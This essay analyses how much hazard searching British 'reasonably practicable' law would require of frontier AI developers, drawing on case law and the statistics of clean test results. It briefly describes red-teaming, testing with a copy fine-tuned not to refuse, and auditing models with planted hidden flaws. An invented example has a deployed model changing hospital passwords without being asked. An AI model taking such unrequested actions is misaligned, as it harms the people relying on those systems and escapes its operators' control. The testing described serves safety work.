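# How much searching for hazards reasonable practicability requires of frontier AI developers

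## What "reasonably practicable" means and what counts as a search for hazards

British health and safety law places a general duty on those who create risks to reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase appears throughout the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and in many related regulations. Broadly, a dutyholder (the person or organisation that creates the risk) must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Parliament set the goal and let dutyholders decide how to meet it, so the same words can cover a scaffold and a chemical works.

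Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Much of their safety work consists of searching for hazards. They test models for dangerous abilities, hire people to attack the models, and monitor how customers use them. No statute expressly applies the reasonably practicable standard to that search. Parts of the law cover AI in the workplace, and a few academics have proposed the standard for frontier models. Beyond that, applying the standard to the search relies on analogy.

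### The test in Edwards v National Coal Board

The leading statement of the test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of a mine road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An owner who shows a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice, has met the duty. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

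The Edwards test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under Edwards, a dutyholder must adopt a measure even if it costs more than the benefit is worth, unless the dutyholder can show that the excess is gross. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff. It says that spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

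HSE has no formula for cases between those extremes. In its principles for inspectors, it takes the view that the greater the risk, the more a measure's cost may exceed its benefit before the measure can be rejected, though it concedes that no authoritative case law settles the point. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE has since withdrawn, gave inspectors of major-hazard sites rough numbers. For a risk that was already nearly acceptable, the cost had to reach at least the value of the benefit, and possibly twice that, before a measure could be rejected. For a risk on the edge of the intolerable, it had to reach at least ten times the benefit. These figures are not binding, but they show the order of magnitude that one part of the regulator had in mind.

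The standard goes by two abbreviations. SFAIRP stands for "so far as is reasonably practicable", the statutory wording. Risk specialists tend to write ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE applies the same tests to both, but a prosecutor has to use whichever phrase the statute contains.

In judging whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable, HSE counts the costs of installation, operation and maintenance, productivity lost as a direct result of the measure, and temporary shutdowns. It subtracts any savings the measure brings the dutyholder. It does not count the dutyholder's ability to pay or the project's financial viability, because that would let a poorer firm run greater risks than a richer one. By analogy, an AI developer could count the direct cost of delaying a release, but not its own shortage of money or the fact that the product would no longer make a profit.

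### Good practice, and what happens without it

Inspectors usually compare what a dutyholder does with "good practice" and seldom do the weighing from scratch. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) uses that term only for standards that the regulator has judged to satisfy the law in a given kind of case. The usual sources are approved codes, HSE guidance and technical standards. Good practice is the minimum, and following it is often enough. It may not be enough where one event could harm many people and the circumstances fall partly outside the recognised standards. In those cases, HSE expects dutyholders to review their accident scenarios and ask whether other measures would reduce the risk further. HSE also gives sound engineering and operational practice more weight than arguments about the probability of failure.

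If a new technology has no relevant good practice, HSE wants dutyholders to follow existing standards as far as they apply, look for further measures that would reduce the risk, and adopt them unless a comparison from "first principles" shows gross disproportion. Frontier AI would probably fall into this category. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems, and that stable scientific consensus is lacking.

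HSE warns inspectors that a practice everyone in an industry follows may still fall short of what the law requires. So if every frontier developer tested its models for a fortnight before release, that alone would not make a fortnight sufficient. HSE also warns that a stricter standard does not become reasonably practicable just because a few firms have adopted it voluntarily, so one developer's six months of testing would not automatically become the standard for its rivals.

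### Hazards, risks and hazards nobody has identified

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A risk is the likelihood of that harm, combined with its severity. In HSE's example of water on a staircase, the water is the hazard, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to slip and how badly they would be hurt.

In AI, a model's ability to break into computer networks is a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place and how well defended the targets are. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York discuss goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a target that does not quite match what they want. They ask whether this is a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, as some definitions in the AI safety literature would suggest. Under HSE's definitions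 it is a hazard even if the potential damage is smaller, and the scale of the damage is part of assessing the risk. Developers who search only for catastrophes are therefore judging severity before they have found any hazards.

A known hazard is one that somebody has described, such as water on stairs or, by now, the possibility that a model will help a criminal write malicious software. A hazard that nobody has identified can do just as much harm, but no one has assessed its risk or chosen a control for it. HSE expects dutyholders to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, since a duty to address every conceivable hazard would be excessive and largely useless. British courts have developed case law on how hard a dutyholder must look to learn what was foreseeable.

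### What a developer's search consists of

Six activities make up most of a frontier developer's hazard search. The examples below are invented, and all involve break-ins to computer networks so that the differences between the activities are clear.

- Listing risk scenarios: staff and invited specialists write down ways in which harm could come about. One entry might be a gang that uses the model to get into a hospital's computers, with the steps the gang would need.
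- Capability evaluation: testers give the model set tasks and measure the result. They might set it fifty practice networks and count how many it breaks into.
- Capability elicitation: testers try to bring out the most the model can do, so that the count does not understate it. They rerun the fifty networks with hacking tools, more attempts and a copy of the model that they have fine-tuned not to refuse.
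- Red-teaming: people play the adversary. A tester poses as a security student and tries to coax the finished product into writing an attack it should decline to write. In open-ended red-teaming the testers have no list of hazards to check and follow up whatever looks odd.
- Outside testing: the developer gives access to people who do not depend on it, such as a government institute, and they run break-in exercises of their own design.
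- Monitoring after release: the developer goes through usage records and incident reports. It might find that customers have connected the model to hospital booking systems, and that it changes passwords there without anyone having asked.

The activities can find different things. The fifty practice networks give a better estimate of a hazard that somebody has already named, but probably no one would have listed the booking system. Older industries have methods for listing hazards. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, a team works through a process using guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what would follow if each part departed from its design in that way. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods are hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because engineers developed them for bounded, deterministic systems with an intended behaviour to deviate from.

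They also find gaps in current AI practice. Many developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and deal less systematically with what it is connected to and who has access to it. Published catalogues of AI risks help, but can seem more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, which over-represent events that drew publicity relative to those that were likely or severe. Many harms also appear only after other companies have built a model into their own products, long after the developer has done most of its testing.

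Feakins and colleagues also argue that the AI literature on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) relies too heavily on tests at the point of release. Aircraft engines are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at them are one step among many. If they are right, a developer that waits until training is over to look for hazards starts late, however thorough its tests.

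### Why the test is awkward for a search

The Edwards computation compares the cost of a measure with the risk it removes. In Edwards, the court knew that the hazard was a mine roof falling, and could judge how likely a fall was and what propping would cost. A search for hazards removes no risk by itself. If testers find a hazard, the risk falls only when the developer acts on the finding, and if they find nothing, the model is as dangerous as before. The benefit of another month of testing depends on whether there is a hidden hazard, whether that month's work would find it, and how much harm the developer would then prevent. Nobody can know these quantities in advance, though there are ways to estimate them.

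Estimates of AI risk are poor even for hazards that people have named. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the reasons: there is little data from past incidents, why the systems fail is poorly understood, and many of the risks may involve "unknown unknowns". They also point out that companies know what models can do, while governments have the intelligence about malicious actors.

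HSE requires a more rigorous argument when the initial risk is greater, which also creates a circularity for new models. The initial risk of a slippery staircase is roughly apparent before anyone assesses it. A developer learns the initial risk of a new model partly through the search for hazards, but that risk is supposed to determine how deep the search goes. A developer that searched little would therefore have little evidence that it ought to have searched more. Only evidence from outside the search can resolve this, such as hazards found in comparable models or the fact that a model is more capable than any before it.

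HSE treats identifying hazards as part of the risk assessment that statute requires, and the choice of control measures follows from that assessment. Edwards was about a control measure, so applying gross disproportion to the depth of the search extends the test beyond that case. The extension is natural, because searching also takes money, time and trouble.

### Where the standard has force, and its standing for AI

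The standard is law in Great Britain for risks that arise from work, and HSE holds whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it. HSE set out its position on AI in January 2026. According to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a trade-press account, the regulator treats AI as covered by existing health and safety law. HSE regulates AI where its use affects health and safety in the workplaces it oversees, and employers there must assess the risks and control them so far as is reasonably practicable. It plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI.

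Those duties fall mainly on the business that uses an AI system. Section 6 of the 1974 Act comes closest to covering the developer, because it applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. The government said in a written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the section applies to AI and machine learning software. The section requires such testing and examination as may be necessary to ensure that the article is safe, but leaves the supplier to devise sufficient tests. This is close to a duty to search for hazards. How far it reaches is uncertain, because a minister's answer is not a court ruling and a general-purpose model that millions of people use at home does not fit easily into the category of articles for use at work. No court appears to have applied the Edwards test to a frontier developer.

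Section 18 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 defines "reasonably practicable" and includes gross disproportion in the definition. The harmonised state and territory Acts follow it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that such a duty makes using a tool obligatory once the tool outperforms a human and is cost-efficient. Mondaq's *Is AI Raising The Bar On Your WHS Obligations?*, written for Australian employers, predicts the same for AI safety controls at work. If this reasoning also applies to hazard searches, developers would owe more testing each time automated testing became cheaper.

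Two other sources discuss who should carry the duty. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the British legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused" and complained that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often worse placed to identify risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also argues for putting the burden on developers, because they have more and earlier information and can absorb the cost. The point about information fits the British test well. The point about cost is not relevant to that test, because HSE refuses to consider ability to pay, though it may be a good reason for a legislature to use in choosing whom to regulate.

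Few people advocate reasonable practicability as a rule for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues describe ALARP as one of several criteria that other industries use, but do not propose it. Feakins and colleagues argue for it briefly, in response to a problem with how risk is usually assessed. Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite, which makes the risk look infinite too. No developer could then show that the model was safe enough. Feakins and colleagues suggest that under ALARP, the party that owns the risk could still decide to deploy once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

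This helpfully moves attention from the total risk to the difference that one more measure would make, but it does not remove the problem of an infinite loss. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. If the loss is infinite, the month's benefit, which is half a millionth of that loss, is infinite too, and no amount of money or effort spent on it could be disproportionate. The argument works only if the developer puts a finite figure on the worst case, or judges without multiplying probability by loss that the extra month would achieve almost nothing.

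British practice also limits which risks ALARP can justify. Koessler and colleagues explain that regulators commonly set a limit above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and weigh costs only below it. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, that limit is a one in 10,000 chance of death per plant per year. Nobody has set an equivalent limit for a frontier model, so a developer that relied on ALARP today would be weighing costs without the upper limit that is part of the British scheme.

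## The legal duty to look for hazards that are not yet known

Regulation 3 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 requires every employer in Great Britain to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks its work creates, to identify the precautions it needs to take. The assessment must cover employees and anyone else the business puts at risk. The regulation does not specify how thorough the assessment must be, so judges have had to decide, mostly in claims by injured workers whose employers had not recognised the danger.

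### The train handle in Allison

In *Allison v London Underground Ltd* (2008), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether London Underground had trained a driver adequately when nobody there had noticed the risk that injured her. Fidderman describes the case in detail in *Employers must base training on risks they ought to foresee*.

Latona Allison drove trains on the Jubilee Line. To keep a train moving, the driver twists and pushes a spring-loaded control, the dead man's handle, and holds it under pressure for four or five hours of an eight-hour shift. London Underground knew that such handles could cause strain injuries. When it designed the Jubilee Line trains, it consulted two experienced drivers and several experts, including ergonomists, but they mostly discussed the seat and the armrest. The drivers suggested a bevelled end to make the handle more comfortable to grip, and London Underground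 added one without discussing its design in detail.

Allison was five feet one inch tall and had small hands. She found it natural to rest her thumb against the bevelled end of the handle, whereas most male drivers tucked theirs underneath. In 2003 she developed inflammation in the tendon that bends the thumb, which left her unfit to drive. London Underground had taught its drivers to keep their wrists straight but had told them nothing about their thumbs. It had added thumb position to the training by January 2004.

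She sued under a regulation that entitles people who use work equipment to adequate health and safety training. The trial judge rejected her claim, finding that London Underground could not reasonably have foreseen the injury when it designed the trains, because nobody had previously suffered it from the bevelled handle. He held that the training was adequate because it dealt with the risks London Underground had actually foreseen. Allison appealed only against the ruling on training, but Lady Justice Smith, who gave the leading judgment on appeal, said in passing that she doubted the finding on foreseeability too.

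In the Court of Appeal, Smith held that training must meet the risks the employer ought to have known about, meaning those it would have known about had it carried out a suitable and sufficient assessment. An employer therefore has a duty to investigate the risks in its operations and to take professional advice where necessary. Smith rejected the trial judge's approach, which looked only at what London Underground knew. She also rejected judging the training by its result, which would have made London Underground liable even if no amount of care could have prevented the injury. London Underground already knew that prolonged use of these handles could cause strain, and Smith thought that only an ergonomist was likely to be able to assess that risk properly. An adequate assessment of the handle would therefore have involved an ergonomist.

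The court then had to decide what the ergonomist would have found. London Underground's own expert, an ergonomist, had testified that a colleague who examined the handle closely would have advised changes to its design and to the way drivers used it. The trial judge was reluctant to accept that an ergonomist would "necessarily" have noticed the problem with the thumb. Smith held that this was the wrong standard, because a civil claim need only be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. On the evidence, Smith found that the ergonomist would have met that standard and noticed the problem. Drivers would then have learned to tuck their thumbs under the handle, and Allison would probably have escaped injury, so she won her claim.

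A court that follows Allison therefore has to decide what an adequate assessment would have involved, had the employer made one, and whether it would probably have revealed the danger. It then asks what the employer would have had to do about the danger and whether that would probably have prevented the harm. An employer cannot defend itself just by showing that the injury had never happened before.

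An inadequate risk assessment does not make the employer liable for every injury that follows. Two months after Allison, the same court heard a claim by another train driver, David Eaglen, over the seat in his cab. According to *Ergonomics and risk assessments in the court of appeal*, by Thompsons, the solicitors who lost the case, the evidence did not show that an adequate assessment would have made any injury foreseeable. Lord Justice Longmore disagreed with the other two judges on that point. He thought it enough that a reasonable assessment would have cast doubt on the seat and that the driver's health had suffered. In *Couzens v T McGee and Co Ltd* (2009), a makeshift tool fell out of a side pocket in a driver's cab and stopped him from braking. Smith held that his employer was not liable for equipment that it neither knew about nor could reasonably have been expected to know about.

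On the balance of probabilities, a court treats a hazard as one the employer ought to have known about if the missing search had a 60 per cent chance of revealing it. If the chance was 40 per cent, the claim fails. Five independent tests, each with a 40 per cent chance of revealing the hazard, would together have about a 92 per cent chance. If the employer omitted all five, the result therefore depends on whether an adequate assessment would have included one of them or all five.

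### Dugmore: a duty to go out and find the risks

Smith drew on an earlier Court of Appeal decision about latex gloves, *Dugmore v Swansea NHS Trust & Anor*, in which Lady Justice Hale (2002) gave the court's judgment. The claimant was a nurse who had become allergic to latex by about 1994 after wearing powdered gloves at work. In 1997 she picked up an empty glove box and had an anaphylactic attack that ended her nursing career. She sued in negligence and under the regulations on hazardous substances.

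The nurse's negligence claim against the hospital where she had developed the allergy depended on when it ought to have known that gloves could cause the allergy. Articles about the problem had appeared in other countries. The dermatologist who gave evidence for the hospitals had privately concluded in the early 1990s that nobody should be using powdered latex gloves. He pressed that view on the Medical Devices Agency, the government body responsible, when it consulted on the matter in 1995, but failed to persuade it. The agency issued its bulletin on latex allergy in April 1996, when the nurse already had the allergy. Hale held that the trial judge could hardly have found that the hospital should have known before then, so this part of the claim failed.

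The claim under the regulations succeeded. Employers had to prevent exposure to hazardous substances or, where prevention was not reasonably practicable, control it adequately. As worded, the duty did not depend on whether the employer could have foreseen the risk. Vinyl gloves were available and could easily have replaced the latex ones. Hale added that even if the size of the risk had mattered, the employer had to go out and find out about it, and could have done so from the published material.

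The hospital in Dugmore was liable for failing to prevent exposure rather than for searching badly, although lawyers sometimes cite the case for a general duty to search. Hale called it irrelevant whether an assessment would have revealed the danger. The decision is therefore stricter than Allison, and it depends closely on the wording of the hazardous substances regulations. It is still useful here because the court applied two legal standards to the same articles. The articles were not enough to show that a reasonable employer would have known of the risk, but they were enough to show that an employer with a strict duty could have found out what it needed to do.

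### Kennedy: looking for the remedy as well

In *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016), a Scottish case, the Supreme Court approved the approach in Allison in a judgment by Lord Reed and Lord Hodge. Miss Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, slipped on an untreated path on her way to a client in December 2010, after weeks of snow and ice, and injured her wrist. Her employer, Cordia, had recorded an average of four such accidents a year since 2005. It had rated the risk "tolerable" and told its carers to wear suitable footwear.

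Cordia already knew about the hazard, since its own health and safety manager agreed in evidence that somebody was bound to fall. But it had never looked into a remedy. Attachments that improve a shoe's grip on ice were on sale at modest cost, and other employers, including several Scottish councils, gave them to staff. The Supreme Court held that Cordia should have inquired into ways of reducing the risk. If it had, it would have learned about the attachments. The duty to look therefore covers precautions as well as hazards.

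Lord Reed and Lord Hodge agreed with Smith that a court should consider the risk assessment before the precautions, and they extended that approach to the common law. In a Scottish case of 1909, Lord Dunedin had said that an employer who failed to take a precaution was negligent only if other employers commonly took it, or if it was so obviously needed that neglecting it would be folly. The Supreme Court called this outdated. Reasonable employers now assess their risks, so an employer can be negligent for failing to look for risks that are not obvious. The risk in Kennedy was obvious, so the court did not have to say how far that principle goes.

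The Supreme Court also explained why an employer owes a carer more than it would owe an ordinary pedestrian. Kennedy could not stay at home or choose a safer path, because her employer decided where and when she went. The court also upheld the trial judge's decision to hear a former factory inspector's evidence on how he would have rated the risk and what other employers did. Claimants usually need such a witness to show what an adequate assessment would have found.

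### Baker: the knowledge and standards of the time

Lord Mance (2011) limited the duty to look for hazards in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited*. Mrs Baker had lost a little of her hearing after working in a knitting factory where the noise reached about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. In 1972 the Department of Employment had published a code of practice that set a limit of 90 decibels and made clear that the limit would not protect everyone. The trial judge found that an employer who researched the question in the mid-1970s could have estimated the risk below 90 decibels. He still held that an employer of average knowledge could rely on the official limit until the late 1980s and did not have to ask which of its own workers were at risk, and Lord Mance agreed.

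The Court of Appeal disagreed, in a judgment also given by Lady Justice Smith. She thought that by early 1977 an average-sized employer could have measured the risk using a published British Standard, and that, allowing time to provide ear protectors, its workplace was legally unsafe from 1978. The reasoning was much the same as in Allison. The Supreme Court allowed the employers' appeals. Lord Mance held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. He objected that Smith would have required employers to take expert advice and measure a risk when nobody then expected them to.

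He also rejected her suggestion that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is at least substantially disproportionate, calling it an unjustified addition to the statute. This is hard to reconcile with the gross disproportion test from Edwards v National Coal Board. But he was giving his own view on a point he did not need to decide, and HSE still applies the Edwards test.

The trial judge in the test cases that began the noise litigation treated two large employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, more severely than the rest. He applied the standard test for employers' negligence, which comes from Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold, a 1968 case about an industrial cancer. An employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge, and one that knows more than average about the risks may have to do more than average about them. By 1983 both companies understood that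 noise below 90 decibels was harming some workers. He held them liable from 1985, but average employers only from 1990. He admitted that it looked unattractive to penalise companies with safety departments and medical officers while others could "wallow in relative ignorance".

Lord Mance would have treated all the employers alike. He agreed that a company should do more if extra resources or diligence gave it new knowledge, but he thought Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had read the same published material as everyone else and merely taken a stricter view of it. He was outvoted on this point, so the judge's distinction stood.

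Courts also accept that some hazards cannot be found by searching. Lord Mance discussed Marshall v Gotham (1954), in which a mine roof fell because of a rare geological fault that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. The owner could have propped every roof in the mine, but the House of Lords decided that this was not reasonably practicable, partly because the danger was so rare and props would have given only limited protection.

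Parties argue at length over what people knew at a given date. In *White Ors v SSHSC and Cuthbert v Taylor Woodrow* (2024), two asbestos claims in the Court of Appeal, the parties went through the historical literature document by document to settle whether the employers should have foreseen the injuries.

### Australian, New Zealand and American law

Australia and New Zealand include the knowledge test in their statutory definitions of "reasonably practicable". Under section 18 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011, and almost identically under section 22 of New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, a dutyholder has to weigh, among other things, how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, and what the dutyholder knows or "ought reasonably to know" about the hazard and ways of dealing with it. The dutyholder considers cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate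 to the risk, only after assessing the extent of the risk and the available ways of reducing it.

An Australian company therefore cannot argue that its risk looked small merely because it never investigated. The definition mentions the cost of reducing a risk but not of finding out about it, so any limit on how hard the company must look has to come mainly from the word "reasonably".

American product liability law puts the duty on manufacturers, who resemble AI developers more closely than employers do. In Borel v Fibreboard (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with the science and test their products, and more dangerous products required more testing. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, wrote in 1998 that sellers are responsible for whatever reasonable testing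 would have revealed.

Many American courts do not treat a failure to test as a separate ground for suing. A claimant can use the failure to explain why a product had a defective design or lacked a warning, but must then show what the tests would have found, much as Allison had to show what an ergonomist would have found. American courts have not settled whether a general-purpose AI model is a product under these rules.

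### Can the cost of searching excuse a failure to search?

A company might argue that three more months of testing would have cost £20m, which was grossly disproportionate to any risk it knew of. Whether that is a defence depends on how one reads the law.

On one reading, searching for hazards is a safety measure like any other, so a dutyholder may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate. The general duties in the 1974 Act support this reading, because they apply only so far as is reasonably practicable and looking for hazards is part of ensuring safety. The common law standard of keeping reasonably abreast also supports it, as does Lord Mance's reluctance to make employers measure risks that nobody expected them to measure.

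The problem is the circularity noted earlier. A company that has barely searched knows of hardly any risk, so weighing cost against known risk would favour the companies that know least. Smith's test in Allison prevents this by basing the risk on what an adequate assessment would have shown. But if the risk is measured that way, the company already has to meet a standard of adequate searching before anyone can weigh costs.

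The other reading is that searching is a prior duty with its own standard. Regulation 3 fits this reading well, because employers "shall make" a suitable and sufficient assessment, with no exception for what is not reasonably practicable. The duty to train has similar mandatory wording, and Smith said that an employer cannot plead that training was too expensive or took too long. She was not asked whether the same applies to assessments, but it is hard to see why it would not. In Kennedy the Supreme Court treated the assessment as logically prior to the choice of precautions, and under the Australian definition the dutyholder considers cost only after assessing the risk.

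A prior duty would not require unlimited searching. Smith said that making training compulsory does not turn "adequate" into "perfect", and the same should hold for "sufficient". Cost can influence how a company carries out its assessment. It may choose the cheaper of two methods that work equally well, and a small shop does not need the kind of study a refinery does. But price does not justify leaving out something that an adequate assessment needs. On this reading, if London Underground could not afford an ergonomist, it should not have brought in the new handle.

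Treating search as an ordinary measure does not always favor the company. Where the law requires what is reasonably practicable, the company has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Where it requires an adequate assessment, the claimant or prosecutor generally has to prove that the assessment was inadequate. A company with poor records of why it stopped testing might therefore prefer to have its search judged for adequacy.

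Regulation 3 is better read as imposing a prior duty to look for hazards. Baker is the main authority against this reading, but it concerned exposure before 1990, when employers had no general statutory duty to assess risks. In Kennedy the Supreme Court said that the spread of that duty had changed the context in which courts apply the common law. The two cases are therefore compatible. An employer today has to ask what the risks are, and Baker still governs what answer it should have reached at the time. No court seems to have said this explicitly. The general duties in the 1974 Act still let employers weigh costs, so a company that had met regulation 3 could argue that further searching was grossly disproportionate.

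### What changed in 2013

Allison and the nurse in Dugmore both won under regulations alone. Since the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, injured workers have generally been unable to sue for breach of health and safety regulations and have had to prove negligence instead. Ampersand Advocates' *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016), a note from the group of advocates to which Kennedy's junior counsel belonged, argues that the regulations still matter in negligence claims because they inform what a reasonable employer would do.

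The difference can decide a case, and on the same evidence the nurse would now lose. Even Kennedy might have lost at common law, because the Supreme Court thought the trial judge's findings were insufficient to show that the lack of attachments had caused her fall. Her claim succeeded because the regulations on protective equipment made causation easier to prove. Allison's prospects are harder to judge, because Smith thought the statutory duty to investigate went further than the common law of 2008, but the decision in Kennedy has since brought the common law closer to it.

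The duty to assess remains in force, and breaching it is still a criminal offence. HSE can act on an inadequate assessment before anyone has been hurt, and does not have to show that a better one would have prevented an injury. Since 2013, the regulator has therefore been the main enforcer of the strongest form of the duty to look.

### A developer that knows more than anyone else

No court has applied these cases to a frontier AI developer, so what follows is inference. Most of the cases concern what an employer owes its own staff. Regulation 3 and the general duties also protect non-employees, but it is uncertain how far they would protect people harmed by a model. Kennedy's point about control may help those people, because someone whose hospital is hacked with the help of a model had no more control over the risk than the carer had over the icy path.

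A developer that runs its own capability tests learns things that nobody else knows. Even on Lord Mance's narrow view, this new knowledge justifies expecting more of a company. The developer could not then rely on an industry average, since few other companies train comparable models and none of them has seen its results. Its own researchers' warnings would probably count as well. In Dugmore, the dermatologist who had worked out the danger early did not work for the hospital. A developer whose own staff had identified a danger and told their managers would find it much harder to say that it could not have known.

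The trial judge in Baker worried that the law favours companies that know less, and a developer might conclude that it is safer not to look for hazards. Allison removes much of that advantage, because a court would treat the developer as knowing what an adequate search would have found. Consulting some experts would not be enough either. London Underground had ergonomists on the project, but they spent most of their time on the seat and the armrest. A developer could make the same mistake by hiring biologists to test for weapons knowledge but nobody who understands the hospital booking systems its customers connect the model to.

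Expert evidence about what a proper search would have found is the hardest part to carry over to frontier AI. Ergonomists belong to an established profession, so one could tell the court with some confidence what another would have noticed. Far fewer people can say what a competent tester would have found in a new model, and many of them work for the developer or its rivals. If they disagreed, an injured person's claim could fail for lack of proof, as Eaglen's did, however poor the developer's search had been.

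Some hazards in a model may be like the geological fault in Marshall v Gotham, which no method of the time could detect. A developer would not be at fault for failing to find them. But the mine owner knew that roofs could fall without warning, so the Lords had to decide whether it should have propped them all. They excused the owner largely because such falls were rare. A court could similarly ask whether a developer that knows its tests can miss hazards should have taken general precautions, such as releasing the model to a few customers at first. Rarity would be a weaker excuse if a missed hazard could hurt thousands of people.

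## What a search that finds nothing shows

In Allison, the Court of Appeal asked whether an ergonomist who examined the train handle would probably have noticed the problem with the thumb. The same question arises when an ergonomist has examined the handle and reported nothing wrong. Her report is strong evidence that the handle is safe if she would almost certainly have noticed a problem, but very weak evidence if she would have missed it nine times out of ten. The strength of the evidence depends on the detection probability, the chance that a given round of searching finds a hazard that is there.

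### How far clean rounds lower the probability

Let $p$ be the probability, before any testing, that a model has a certain hazard, and let $d$ be the detection probability of each round. There are two ways to get $n$ clean rounds. Either the hazard is there and every round missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)^n$, or there is no hazard, which has probability $1-p$. (This assumes that testers never report a hazard that is absent.) After $n$ clean rounds, the probability that the hazard is there is therefore

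$$\frac{p(1-d)^n}{p(1-d)^n + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the developer starts with a 10 per cent probability that the hazard exists. If each round of testing has an even chance of finding it, three clean rounds reduce the probability to about 1.4 per cent. If each round has only a one in ten chance, three clean rounds leave it at about 7.5 per cent, and the developer would need twenty to reach 1.4 per cent. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that it had tested three times and found nothing.

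The chance that a hazard remains after a clean search also depends on how likely it was beforehand. With even odds that the hazard exists, three clean rounds of the better of these two searches would still leave an 11 per cent chance that it does. A model needs more testing to reach the same level of assurance if it is more capable than any before it, or if closely related models turned out to have the hazard.

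Both numbers are hard to obtain, but a developer can at least measure $d$ for some hazards by planting them. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, making it a "model organism", and then see whether auditors who don't know the flaw can find it. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, notes that the auditors in one recent exercise failed. These tests probably overstate how well a search works, because somebody had to think of each flaw before planting it, and $d$ is likely to be lower for hazards nobody has thought of.

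### How often a failure could still happen

Some hazards show up only once in many uses. If a failure happens at a rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. When $r$ is $3/n$, that chance is about 5 per cent. So if $n$ trials produce no failure, the rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses, though the true number may well be zero. To be equally confident of no more than about one failure in a million uses, the developer would need three million clean trials.

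By the same arithmetic, a batch of 3,000 trials has a 95 per cent chance of hitting a failure that happens once in 1,000 uses, a 26 per cent chance if it happens once in 10,000, and a 0.3 per cent chance if it happens once in a million. If the developer had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a one-in-10,000 failure existed, finding no failures in the batch would lower that only to 7.6 per cent.

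The rule of three applies only if the trials are a random sample of how people will use the model, and red-teaming isn't. Red-teamers pick prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so they find failures much faster than ordinary use would. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that testers therefore learn where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is. Three thousand failed attacks by skilled people may be better evidence of safety than 3,000 ordinary conversations, but the rule of three can't give a failure rate for them.

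### Estimating what testers have not yet found

Testers can also judge how complete a search is by how often their new finds repeat old ones. If every report this week describes a hazard already on the list, the list is probably nearly complete, at least for the kind of hazard these testers find, but if half the reports are new, it is not.

Ecologists have worked on this problem for decades, because they too have to estimate how many species they have missed. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied their methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software to see what breaks. Each distinct behaviour, such as a particular path through the code, counts as a species. To estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new species, he divided the number of species seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. Alan Turing developed this formula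 while breaking Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it.

Suppose a fuzzer tries a million inputs without a crash, and 50 of the behaviours it produces appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input does something new is then 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. A first crash would be something new, so, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. The rule of three would give a tighter bound for crashes alone, about three in a million, but the Good–Turing figure has the advantage of covering every new behaviour, including those that nobody has yet learned to recognise as an error.

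Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many hazards remain unfound. Suppose one red team finds 20 hazards in a model and another, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is about 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

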